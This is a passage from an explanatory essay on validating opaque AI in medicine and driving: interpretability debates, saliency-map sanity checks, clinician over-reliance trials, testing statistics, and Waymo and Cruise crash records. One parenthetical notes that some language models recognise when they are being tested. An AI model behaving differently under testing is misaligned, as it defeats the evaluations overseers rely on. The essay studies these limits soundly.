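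### Is validated accuracy enough?

Caruana takes the case to show that using a model nobody understands can be dangerous. The philosopher Alex John London drew a different conclusion in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still not sure how lithium stabilises mood. They have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. London therefore wants regulators to establish that a model is accurate at a particular task and restrict it to that task. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because patients are harmed when doctors use a less accurate one.

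London and Caruana largely agree about what went wrong with the pneumonia model. Both think it was correct about deaths under standard care but unsuited to deciding who needs that care. But London thinks the remedy is to understand what the data can support and to test the model for its intended use, which does not require reading its internal rule.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related position called computational reliabilism, in which evidence that a process is reliable can justify trusting its results even if nobody can follow the process. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, lists their four kinds of evidence: validation, robustness checks, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The pneumonia network would have done well on validation as the team then practised it, but it had no record of use. Experts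 did catch the asthma rule, but only because another model had made it visible. Grote finds the four conditions too vague to help much in deciding whether a given medical model is good enough. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, see a further gap between epistemic and normative justification, roughly between good reason to believe a result and good reason to act on it. The asthma prediction illustrates this gap because it was true of the patients in the records but was a bad reason to send anyone home.

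The pneumonia data are good evidence for Rudin's case for interpretable models. The readable model scored best of those that Caruana and colleagues compared, so a hospital would have lost no accuracy by choosing it. Rudin also argues that readable results can make the next version of a model more accurate, because they help developers find problems in the data. For example, the odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for a value that was normal or missing.

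Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning black boxes. But they argue that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if a clinician interprets it properly and acts on it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would lead to better results, especially if they find the algorithm opaque. A slightly less accurate model could therefore do more good if clinicians will use it. This is plausible, but it rests on studies of how people react to algorithms. A trial in which patients did better with the readable model would be much stronger evidence. Clinicians' reluctance may also fade as they get used to opaque models.

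### What kind of validation would have caught the rule

Randomly assigning pneumonia patients to hospital or home would have been the most direct way to expose the asthma rule. Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because it would have sent home some severely ill patients whom any doctor would have admitted.

They suggested randomising clinicians instead, so that some would see the model's predictions and others would not. The model would pass if patients whose clinicians saw the predictions did at least as well as the other patients and more of them stayed at home. This is close to the kind of trial London recommends. But it could easily have missed the asthma rule. Doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous, so they might have ignored the model's advice about those patients, and the faulty model would have passed. If they had followed the advice, the trial could have revealed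 the fault only through harm to asthma patients.

Even then, the harm might not have been visible in the overall result. Suppose each group had 10,000 patients, 11% normally died, and the model's advice caused eight extra deaths among people with asthma. Each group would have about 1,100 deaths, and chance alone would often make the totals differ by several dozen. The researchers would have to compare asthma patients separately to have a chance of detecting the effect, and even that comparison might not be conclusive with only eight extra deaths.

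Safer methods were available. Cooper and colleagues planned to use data from another study that included patients treated at home as well as in hospital. This would have put nobody at additional risk, but doctors would mostly have sent home the mildest asthma cases, so the comparison could still have misled. A hospital could also have run the network without showing doctors its predictions, and looked for groups of patients whom the network rated low-risk but doctors kept admitting. Asthma patients might well have been one of these groups.

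The easiest option was a counterfactual test. A researcher could have taken the test records, changed "asthma" to "no asthma" and rerun the network. If the predicted risk went up, the network had learned to treat asthma as lowering risk. Repeating this for the other variables would have taken little work and might have exposed similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. Researchers could probably have found the network's simplest dangerous rules with only black-box access. Rules that depend on several variables at once are harder to find because the number of combinations grows quickly.

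This weakens the claim that only an interpretable model could have revealed the problem. But the counterfactual test also differs from the validation that London describes, because it doesn't measure accuracy. It produces a rough account of how the model responds to asthma, and a doctor then has to judge whether that response makes sense. Finding the problem depended on medical knowledge, so a pattern that no doctor recognised as wrong would have been missed either way.

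London's standard would still have ruled out using the network for admission decisions, since nobody had validated it on patients treated at home. Applied consistently, it would also have ruled out the logistic regression model and the edited additive model, which hadn't been validated on those patients either. Inspecting a model lets researchers remove known dangers before a trial, but they still have to run the trial. Researchers have tested simpler tools this way. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used data from 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five classes. Later studies of thousands of patients in several countries found that using the rule improved care.

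The comparison with drugs has other limits. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that developers can examine and correct a model far more cheaply than a drug company can revise a drug, so they have less excuse for skipping that step. Grote adds that drug trial results usually carry over to other clinics better than model trial results do. He cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

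### Approximate explanations and shortcuts in images

The 1990s researchers might have kept their network if they could have explained its predictions afterwards. SHAP, a widely used post hoc method, compares one patient's prediction with the average and divides the difference among the patient's characteristics. For an asthma patient, it might have listed asthma as lowering the risk, which would have alarmed a doctor.

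Critics object that post hoc explanation methods only approximate what a model does. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model itself, so nobody would need the original. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also reports more practical objections. In one study, post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. In another, the methods could fail to reveal that a model relied on a spurious pattern if the user did not already know about the pattern.

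The authors still think the explanations are worth having. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. An approximate explanation can help a user predict how a model's output will change when a patient's details change. (Whether it leads clinicians to better decisions is a separate question, on which experiments have had mixed results.)

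Post hoc explanations are more useful for finding faults in a model than for certifying that it has none. If an explanation shows asthma lowering the predicted risk, researchers can check this directly by rerunning the model, so an approximate explanation does little harm. An explanation that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the method may have missed a problem.

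Image models are harder to correct because they have no asthma variable to read or switch off. Grote describes a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were highly accurate in testing, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. They had learned shortcuts, like the star-and-moon network. Testing on stored images from other hospitals may reveal the fault without putting any patient at risk, so London's emphasis on validation works better here than in the asthma case.

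Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, can also expose an obvious shortcut such as a text marker. They are less helpful when the highlighted area is the lung itself, because they show which part of the image mattered but not how the network used it. Grote doubts that very simple models can handle such tasks, and prefers neural networks with some interpretable parts. One example is a network that reads mammograms by comparing each new case with earlier ones, as radiologists do.

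Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring conclude that no single technique will solve the problem of opaque medical AI. Besides explanations, they call for training clinicians, introducing models cautiously and in ways that can be reversed, and monitoring them closely in use. Monitoring would have been a poor safeguard against the asthma rule, because it could have found the error only after doctors had begun sending asthma patients home.

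## Clinicians shown explanations from a faulty AI

The pneumonia team could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because it was written out in a readable model. Clinicians who use a model to read X-rays don't get such a clear explanation. Some systems show them a saliency map, often called a heat map, as a coloured overlay on the X-ray. The hope is that clinicians will disregard the prediction if they see the colour in the wrong place. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023.

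### The vignette study

Jabbour's team recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They worked through nine vignettes online between April 2022 and January 2023. Each vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure, meaning the lungs could no longer work adequately, and gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

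The clinicians did the first two vignettes without help, as a baseline. In the next six they saw an AI model's rating for each of the three diagnoses, and in another they saw advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some ratings came from a standard model that was reasonably accurate, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.

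A random half of the clinicians (226) saw a heat map with each rating, and the other 231 saw the rating alone. Clinicians should have been able to spot the fault from the biased models' maps. For example, the map for patients over 80 highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia.

The Hospitalist gives the results as changes from the baseline accuracy of 73%:

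| | Rating alone | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (about 76%) | +4.4 points (about 77%) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (about 62%) | −9.1 points (about 64%) |

The maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.2 points with the biased models, which was not statistically significant, and by 1.5 points with the standard model. If clinicians had used the maps to spot bad predictions, the gain should have been far larger with the biased models than with the standard one. Without the maps, most of the loss in accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, and the maps did little to prevent these false alarms.

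Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice the fault because the maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. But to make use of that, a clinician had to realise that bone density was a proxy for age, conclude that the rating was worthless, and then disregard it when making the diagnosis.

### How a heat map is made

An image model turns the brightness values of an image, x, into a score S for a diagnosis such as pneumonia. The simplest kind of heat map shows the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is how much the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, makes a coarser map by adding up the patterns of activity in the network's last image-processing layer, each weighted by how strongly it affects the score.

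Some other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which can make a map look sensible whatever the network has learned. Suppose an image has two black background pixels with brightness 0 and two object pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.8. If the gradients are 5, −3, 2 and −4, the map's values are 0, 0, 1.8 and −3.2. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers might change the gradients to −1, 4, −6 and 3, and the map's values to 0, 0, −5.4 and 2.4. The background is blank and the object stands out in both maps, even though the second comes from a network with random weights.

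In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as that learning is destroyed. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed even when every weight was random. In maps from methods that multiply by pixel brightness, the outline of a bird remained visible long after the map's values had lost their original ranking.

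In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong answers and did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as though the network had recognised it. Many of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that finds sharp changes in brightness. People expect a network to use an object's outline, so a map that shows the outline looks like a good explanation.

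Not everyone considers these tests conclusive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a modified version that uses images combining several objects, and Guided Backpropagation passes it. Whether a method fails therefore depends partly on the test images. A hospital would still need test results for the method it planned to use, because nobody can tell from a saliency map's appearance whether it reflects the model.

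Even a faithful map can look reassuring if the network relies on an irrelevant feature inside the lungs. Neither problem explains Jabbour's result, because her maps did point to irrelevant areas and the clinicians still followed the model.

### Showing people the actual rule

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they could see the model's real rule. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature. Some could see these amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price.

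People who saw a simple two-feature rule were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better on average by accepting the model's figure than by adjusting it.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would catch a bad prediction. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price, and people who could see the rule had enough information to object. But in the first two experiments, they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see the rule.

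The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. This suggested that people had been too busy with the numbers to notice how odd the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the rule were again worse at correcting the model, but there was no significant difference among those who did get it.

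The participants were lay people doing a short online task, so the result may not apply to experts. But the researchers used the visible rule to design the trap, reading the model's coefficients and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had plenty of time to look for faults, as a developer or auditor would, while the participants judged one case after another like operators.

### Following wrong advice

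*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI output or inappropriately handing a decision to an AI system. Researchers also call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

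All these experiments used ratings, prices or pictures. Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which a doctor can compare with what they know about the patient. Several recent trials have examined whether this helps.

The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

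Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasons helped radiologists identify its errors, but their more detailed figures only weakly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave reasons and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so the groups did not receive equally good advice. The advantage of seeing reasons remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but the researchers found no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

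When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons agreed with it 30% of the time, and those who saw only the diagnosis agreed between 25% and 31% of the time. The reasons seemed to protect against error only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw that list gave its wrong first choice as their own answer in at least 63% of cases. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasons were faulty (94%) as when they were sound (91%), which suggests that they were not checking the reasoning closely.

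In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first saw only a model's answer to a case, then saw its chain of thought before a later attempt at the same case. When the answer was misleading, the chain of thought did not undo the harm, although the estimates were very imprecise.

A doctor can read the medical literature a model cites, so references might seem safer than the model's own account. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers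 but abandoned 23 right ones.

The passages had opposite effects depending on whether the model was right. When a physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the passages at random, so questions that yield a convincing passage for a wrong answer may just be harder. Still, a passage about the right disease can easily look like proof of a claim it does not contain.

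### What the pooled evidence shows

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks in many fields. People with an AI system that explained its predictions did better than people with no help. But explanations added little to what people gained from the predictions alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

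The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* seems more encouraging, since 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. But most of the 34 compared clinicians before and after they got help or measured their agreement with the model. Such comparisons can make an improvement that came from the prediction look like an effect of the explanation. For language models, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a model did better on average than clinicians without one, but the evidence had substantial risks of bias and selective publication.

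Explanations can also raise people's average scores while making them worse at catching a model's mistakes. This can happen when the model is usually right and the explanations make people agree with it more often, whether it is right or wrong. To find out whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers have to report results separately for the cases in which the model was wrong, as Chanda and Spitzer did.

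### Better explanations, better training, other uses

Defenders of explanations reply that researchers have mostly tested poor ones. A heat map of a skeleton shows a doctor only indirectly that a model is using the patient's age, and a sentence saying so might have worked. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which clinicians given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong.

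These results show that explanations can help people detect errors, so Jabbour's finding does not always hold. But a developer can write "this model is using age" only after discovering the fault, and would then do better to fix the model than to warn each doctor. An explanation generated automatically for every case has to reveal faults that nobody knows about yet.

Training may also help. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports a trial in which teaching physicians about AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But bad advice can still mislead trained physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unmodified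 advice on six vignettes, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The physicians could ignore the advice and use their normal references, but the group given the errors still scored 14 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have prevented a larger loss.

The apartment experiments suggest changing the interface, for example by flagging unusual cases or asking people for their own estimate first. Asking for an estimate first has limits, since Chanda's physicians all recorded an answer before seeing the model's, and many still gave up a correct one. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research showing that diagnostic suggestions help most before a doctor has formed a hypothesis, so delaying advice to protect doctors from bad suggestions could also make good ones less useful.

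Explanations may also have uses beyond catching errors in the case at hand. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts who received an explanation of an AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and so chose better which tasks to hand over to it. People can also learn a rule by seeing it. In a pilot for the apartment experiments, participants who had seen the two-feature rule made first guesses closer to the model's prediction, before seeing that prediction. Learning the rule is useful if it is sound, but someone who has absorbed the bathroom rule will be less likely to question it.

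These experiments' results count against relying on explanations as the main protection for patients when a model is wrong. A patient might also want an explanation to challenge a decision, but none of the experiments measured that, so the results aren't a reason to withhold explanations from patients.

### From a vignette to a ward

Vignettes let researchers plant errors without endangering anyone, give every clinician the same cases, and compare the answers with a known diagnosis. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference between groups to the explanation. Jabbour's study is therefore good evidence that these clinicians did not use these heat maps to catch these faults, even though the maps showed signs of them.

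The survey is much weaker evidence about how many patients a biased model would harm. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague, and change a treatment that isn't working. Over several months, staff may also learn where a model tends to fail. These could make over-reliance less harmful than it looks in the survey. Interruptions, lack of time, and a long run of correct predictions, which gives people less reason to check, could make it more harmful.

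Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms in Dratsch's main set and in half the vignettes in Pakistan, and a hospital would probably not keep a model that was wrong that often. Without heat maps, the accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians rose 2.9 points with the standard model and fell 11.3 with the biased ones. If those figures held on a ward, the model would lower overall accuracy once it gave biased ratings in more than about a fifth of cases. A vignette study can estimate these changes in accuracy, but finding out how often bad ratings occur requires the hospital's records.

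Some studies are closer to practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned a simulated patient by voice and had to draw out the relevant facts themselves. The researchers measured diagnoses and signs of over-reliance, but not patients' health. Rules on human oversight often assume that doctors will catch a model's mistakes. A hospital that relies on this could check it by recording each doctor's decision alongside the model's advice and the eventual diagnosis, then looking at the cases in which the model was wrong.

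## Driverless taxis: how much safety can be shown by driving

A driverless taxi has no driver to notice a mistake and take over. Remote staff can give the car guidance when a scene is confusing, but the software does the driving, and much of it is learned networks whose rules nobody can read. The case for allowing these cars on the road therefore depends heavily on their driving record. Statistics limit what such a record can prove, and the same limit applies to all behavioural testing, including tests of aircraft software and language models.

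### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials and has the same unknown probability p of failing each one. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck, and statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

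p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

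That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it was safer. The hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far, and about 99 people would die during the test. Injuries are more common, so the same comparison for reported injuries would take 161 million miles.

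Aviation sets a much harder target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the same bound, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this target leaves a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of a thousand aircraft will have such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the US figure excluded software faults. Certifiers judged software by how its developers had worked, because they did not trust any method of measuring its failure rate.

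### Even odds of lasting as long again

An operator with a system that has never failed will want to know how long it is likely to go on working. Littlewood and Strigini worked out an answer for an observer who knows nothing about the system except its record. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, so the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). The observer begins with no view about λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, high values of λ have become less believable, in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all the values of λ, weighted in this way, gives

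P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 100 hours is 91%, and its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 9%.

An observer who had good reason to trust the system beforehand could be more optimistic. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only a thousand, must already be nearly that confident before the test, for reasons other than the test itself.

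Bridge builders get their confidence in a bridge's safety from theory and from safety margins, since a bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal one. Software fails on particular combinations of events, so it has no comparable load to increase. A developer's reputation also provides limited assurance. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

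### What the arithmetic assumes

These results hold only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability record from one environment into a prediction for another. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has built its published record in cities without appreciable snow, so the record is poor evidence about driving in a blizzard. (Some language models break this assumption in another way, by recognising that they are being tested.)

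The trials also have to be independent. Robotaxis in a fleet share software, so if one car mishandles a junction darkened by a power cut, fifty others may do the same that evening. And a thousand trips through one junction test fewer situations than a thousand trips through different ones. In both cases, counting miles overstates n.

Finally, the system must not change. Developers change driving software all the time, often to repair a fault found in the record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make things. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair from behaviour alone was to run the software for a long time afterwards, so strictly, an update sets n back to zero.

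Engineers usually feel that discarding the old driving record after every software update is too harsh, and often it is. If an update changes only how the car displays its arrival time, the old record still counts. But that conclusion depends on how the parts of the software are connected, which the record doesn't show. It is also harder to defend when the update retrains a network.

Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers had to run the software for about 6,400 time units to reach an average of 289 units between failures, or about 22 times that average. To reach an average of 1,054 units, they had to run it for about 70 times the new average. The common faults had shown up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

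### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
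|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and include crashes that were not its fault. The human figures come from police records in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It does not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes how many miles people drive at night.

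In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. Federal rules had required robotaxi companies to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard, including doubtful cases. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers.

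ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS judged the crashes independently but relied on Waymo for the mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and Waymo's competitors do not disclose their miles voluntarily. Nobody outside those companies can therefore calculate how often their cars crash.

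Some critics think the human benchmark is too easy. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that average human traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo has a partial answer in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than people driving recent models, which usually have better safety features. This addresses the objection about old cars better than the one about distracted drivers. Infobae also quotes the safety engineer Phil Koopman, who complains that company dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down strange cases and minor incidents.

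Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash, which the totals don't show. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, when human drivers would have had about 404. Its 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all its injury crashes, were closer to the expected 169. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers rear-ended them only 40% less often, which software can do less to prevent.

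The evidence on injuries is now strong. Even allowing for chance in a count of only three, the reduction in serious crashes is probably at least 85%. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles, but the evidence is weaker for Atlanta, where it had driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and drivers with an average crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles the expected number was about ten, so a count of zero is very unlikely to be luck.

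### What the record shows about deaths

At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would bring about three deaths. Waymo has thus almost reached Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum is for a fleet with no deaths at all. In January 2025 a car travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo that had stopped at a red light, and a man was killed. Waymo's car did nothing wrong, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash. Even one death raises the upper bound on the rate from 1.1 to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human figure. (The comparison is rough, partly because the national rate includes freeways.)

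Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles. If its true death rate were 80% below the national one, it would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that the rate was lower by any amount. The fleet added about 51 million miles in three months in spring 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million in roughly another year and a half.

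By then the software will have changed again. Waymo pools the miles driven by every version because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and compares this to studies of automatic braking that pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but it is less useful for judging the next release. If one version had driven all of that spring's miles without a death, the 3/n bound would show only that its death rate was below 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Injuries are common enough that a bad update would show up in injury data much sooner than in deaths.

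Waymo therefore relies on indirect evidence about deaths. One piece is the fall in serious injuries, which have many of the same causes as deaths. Another is a study in which Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it cannot cover crashes that only a machine would cause, because the simulation was built from human crashes.

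### Why a Cruise robotaxi drove on with a woman beneath it

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues name this as one of two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

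An attentive human driver would have known that something was badly wrong and kept the car still. Engineers at Exponent, a firm Cruise hired to investigate, used the car's recordings to find out why it had moved. The software had registered the impact as a side collision, although the woman had been in front of the car. Cruise had designed the car to pull out of the way of traffic after such a collision. One of the side cameras captured the woman's legs, but the system did not classify or track them as part of a person, so nothing stopped the car from moving off.

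This explanation was more useful than a great many test miles. Cruise estimated in its recall notice to NHTSA that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that a repair had made them rarer than that. Once the engineers knew the sequence of events, they could replay the same situation with new software and see whether the car stayed still. Cruise recalled 950 cars for an update and stated that the car would have stayed still with the new software.

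The logs showed that the software had classified the impact as a side impact and had detected no person to track, but not why a learned network failed to recognise a pair of legs in a camera image. The network may have been trained on too few pictures of people that close to the lens, or the wide angle may have distorted the shape of the legs. Engineers could investigate with counterfactual tests that vary the angle, the lighting or the clothing, but explaining the failure through mechanistic interpretability would be much harder.

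Cruise could stop the dragging without that answer, because its engineers had written the rule for what the car does after a collision and could rewrite it. But the new rule applies only after a collision, so it does nothing for people partly hidden behind a parked van if the network also fails to recognise them. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, there might have been no intermediate conclusions to read, and Exponent's kind of investigation would have been much harder.

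Cruise was also secretive in this case. Its first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Any record of crashes depends on companies describing them fully, and an outsider who reads only the reports cannot notice such an omission.

### Stopped school buses

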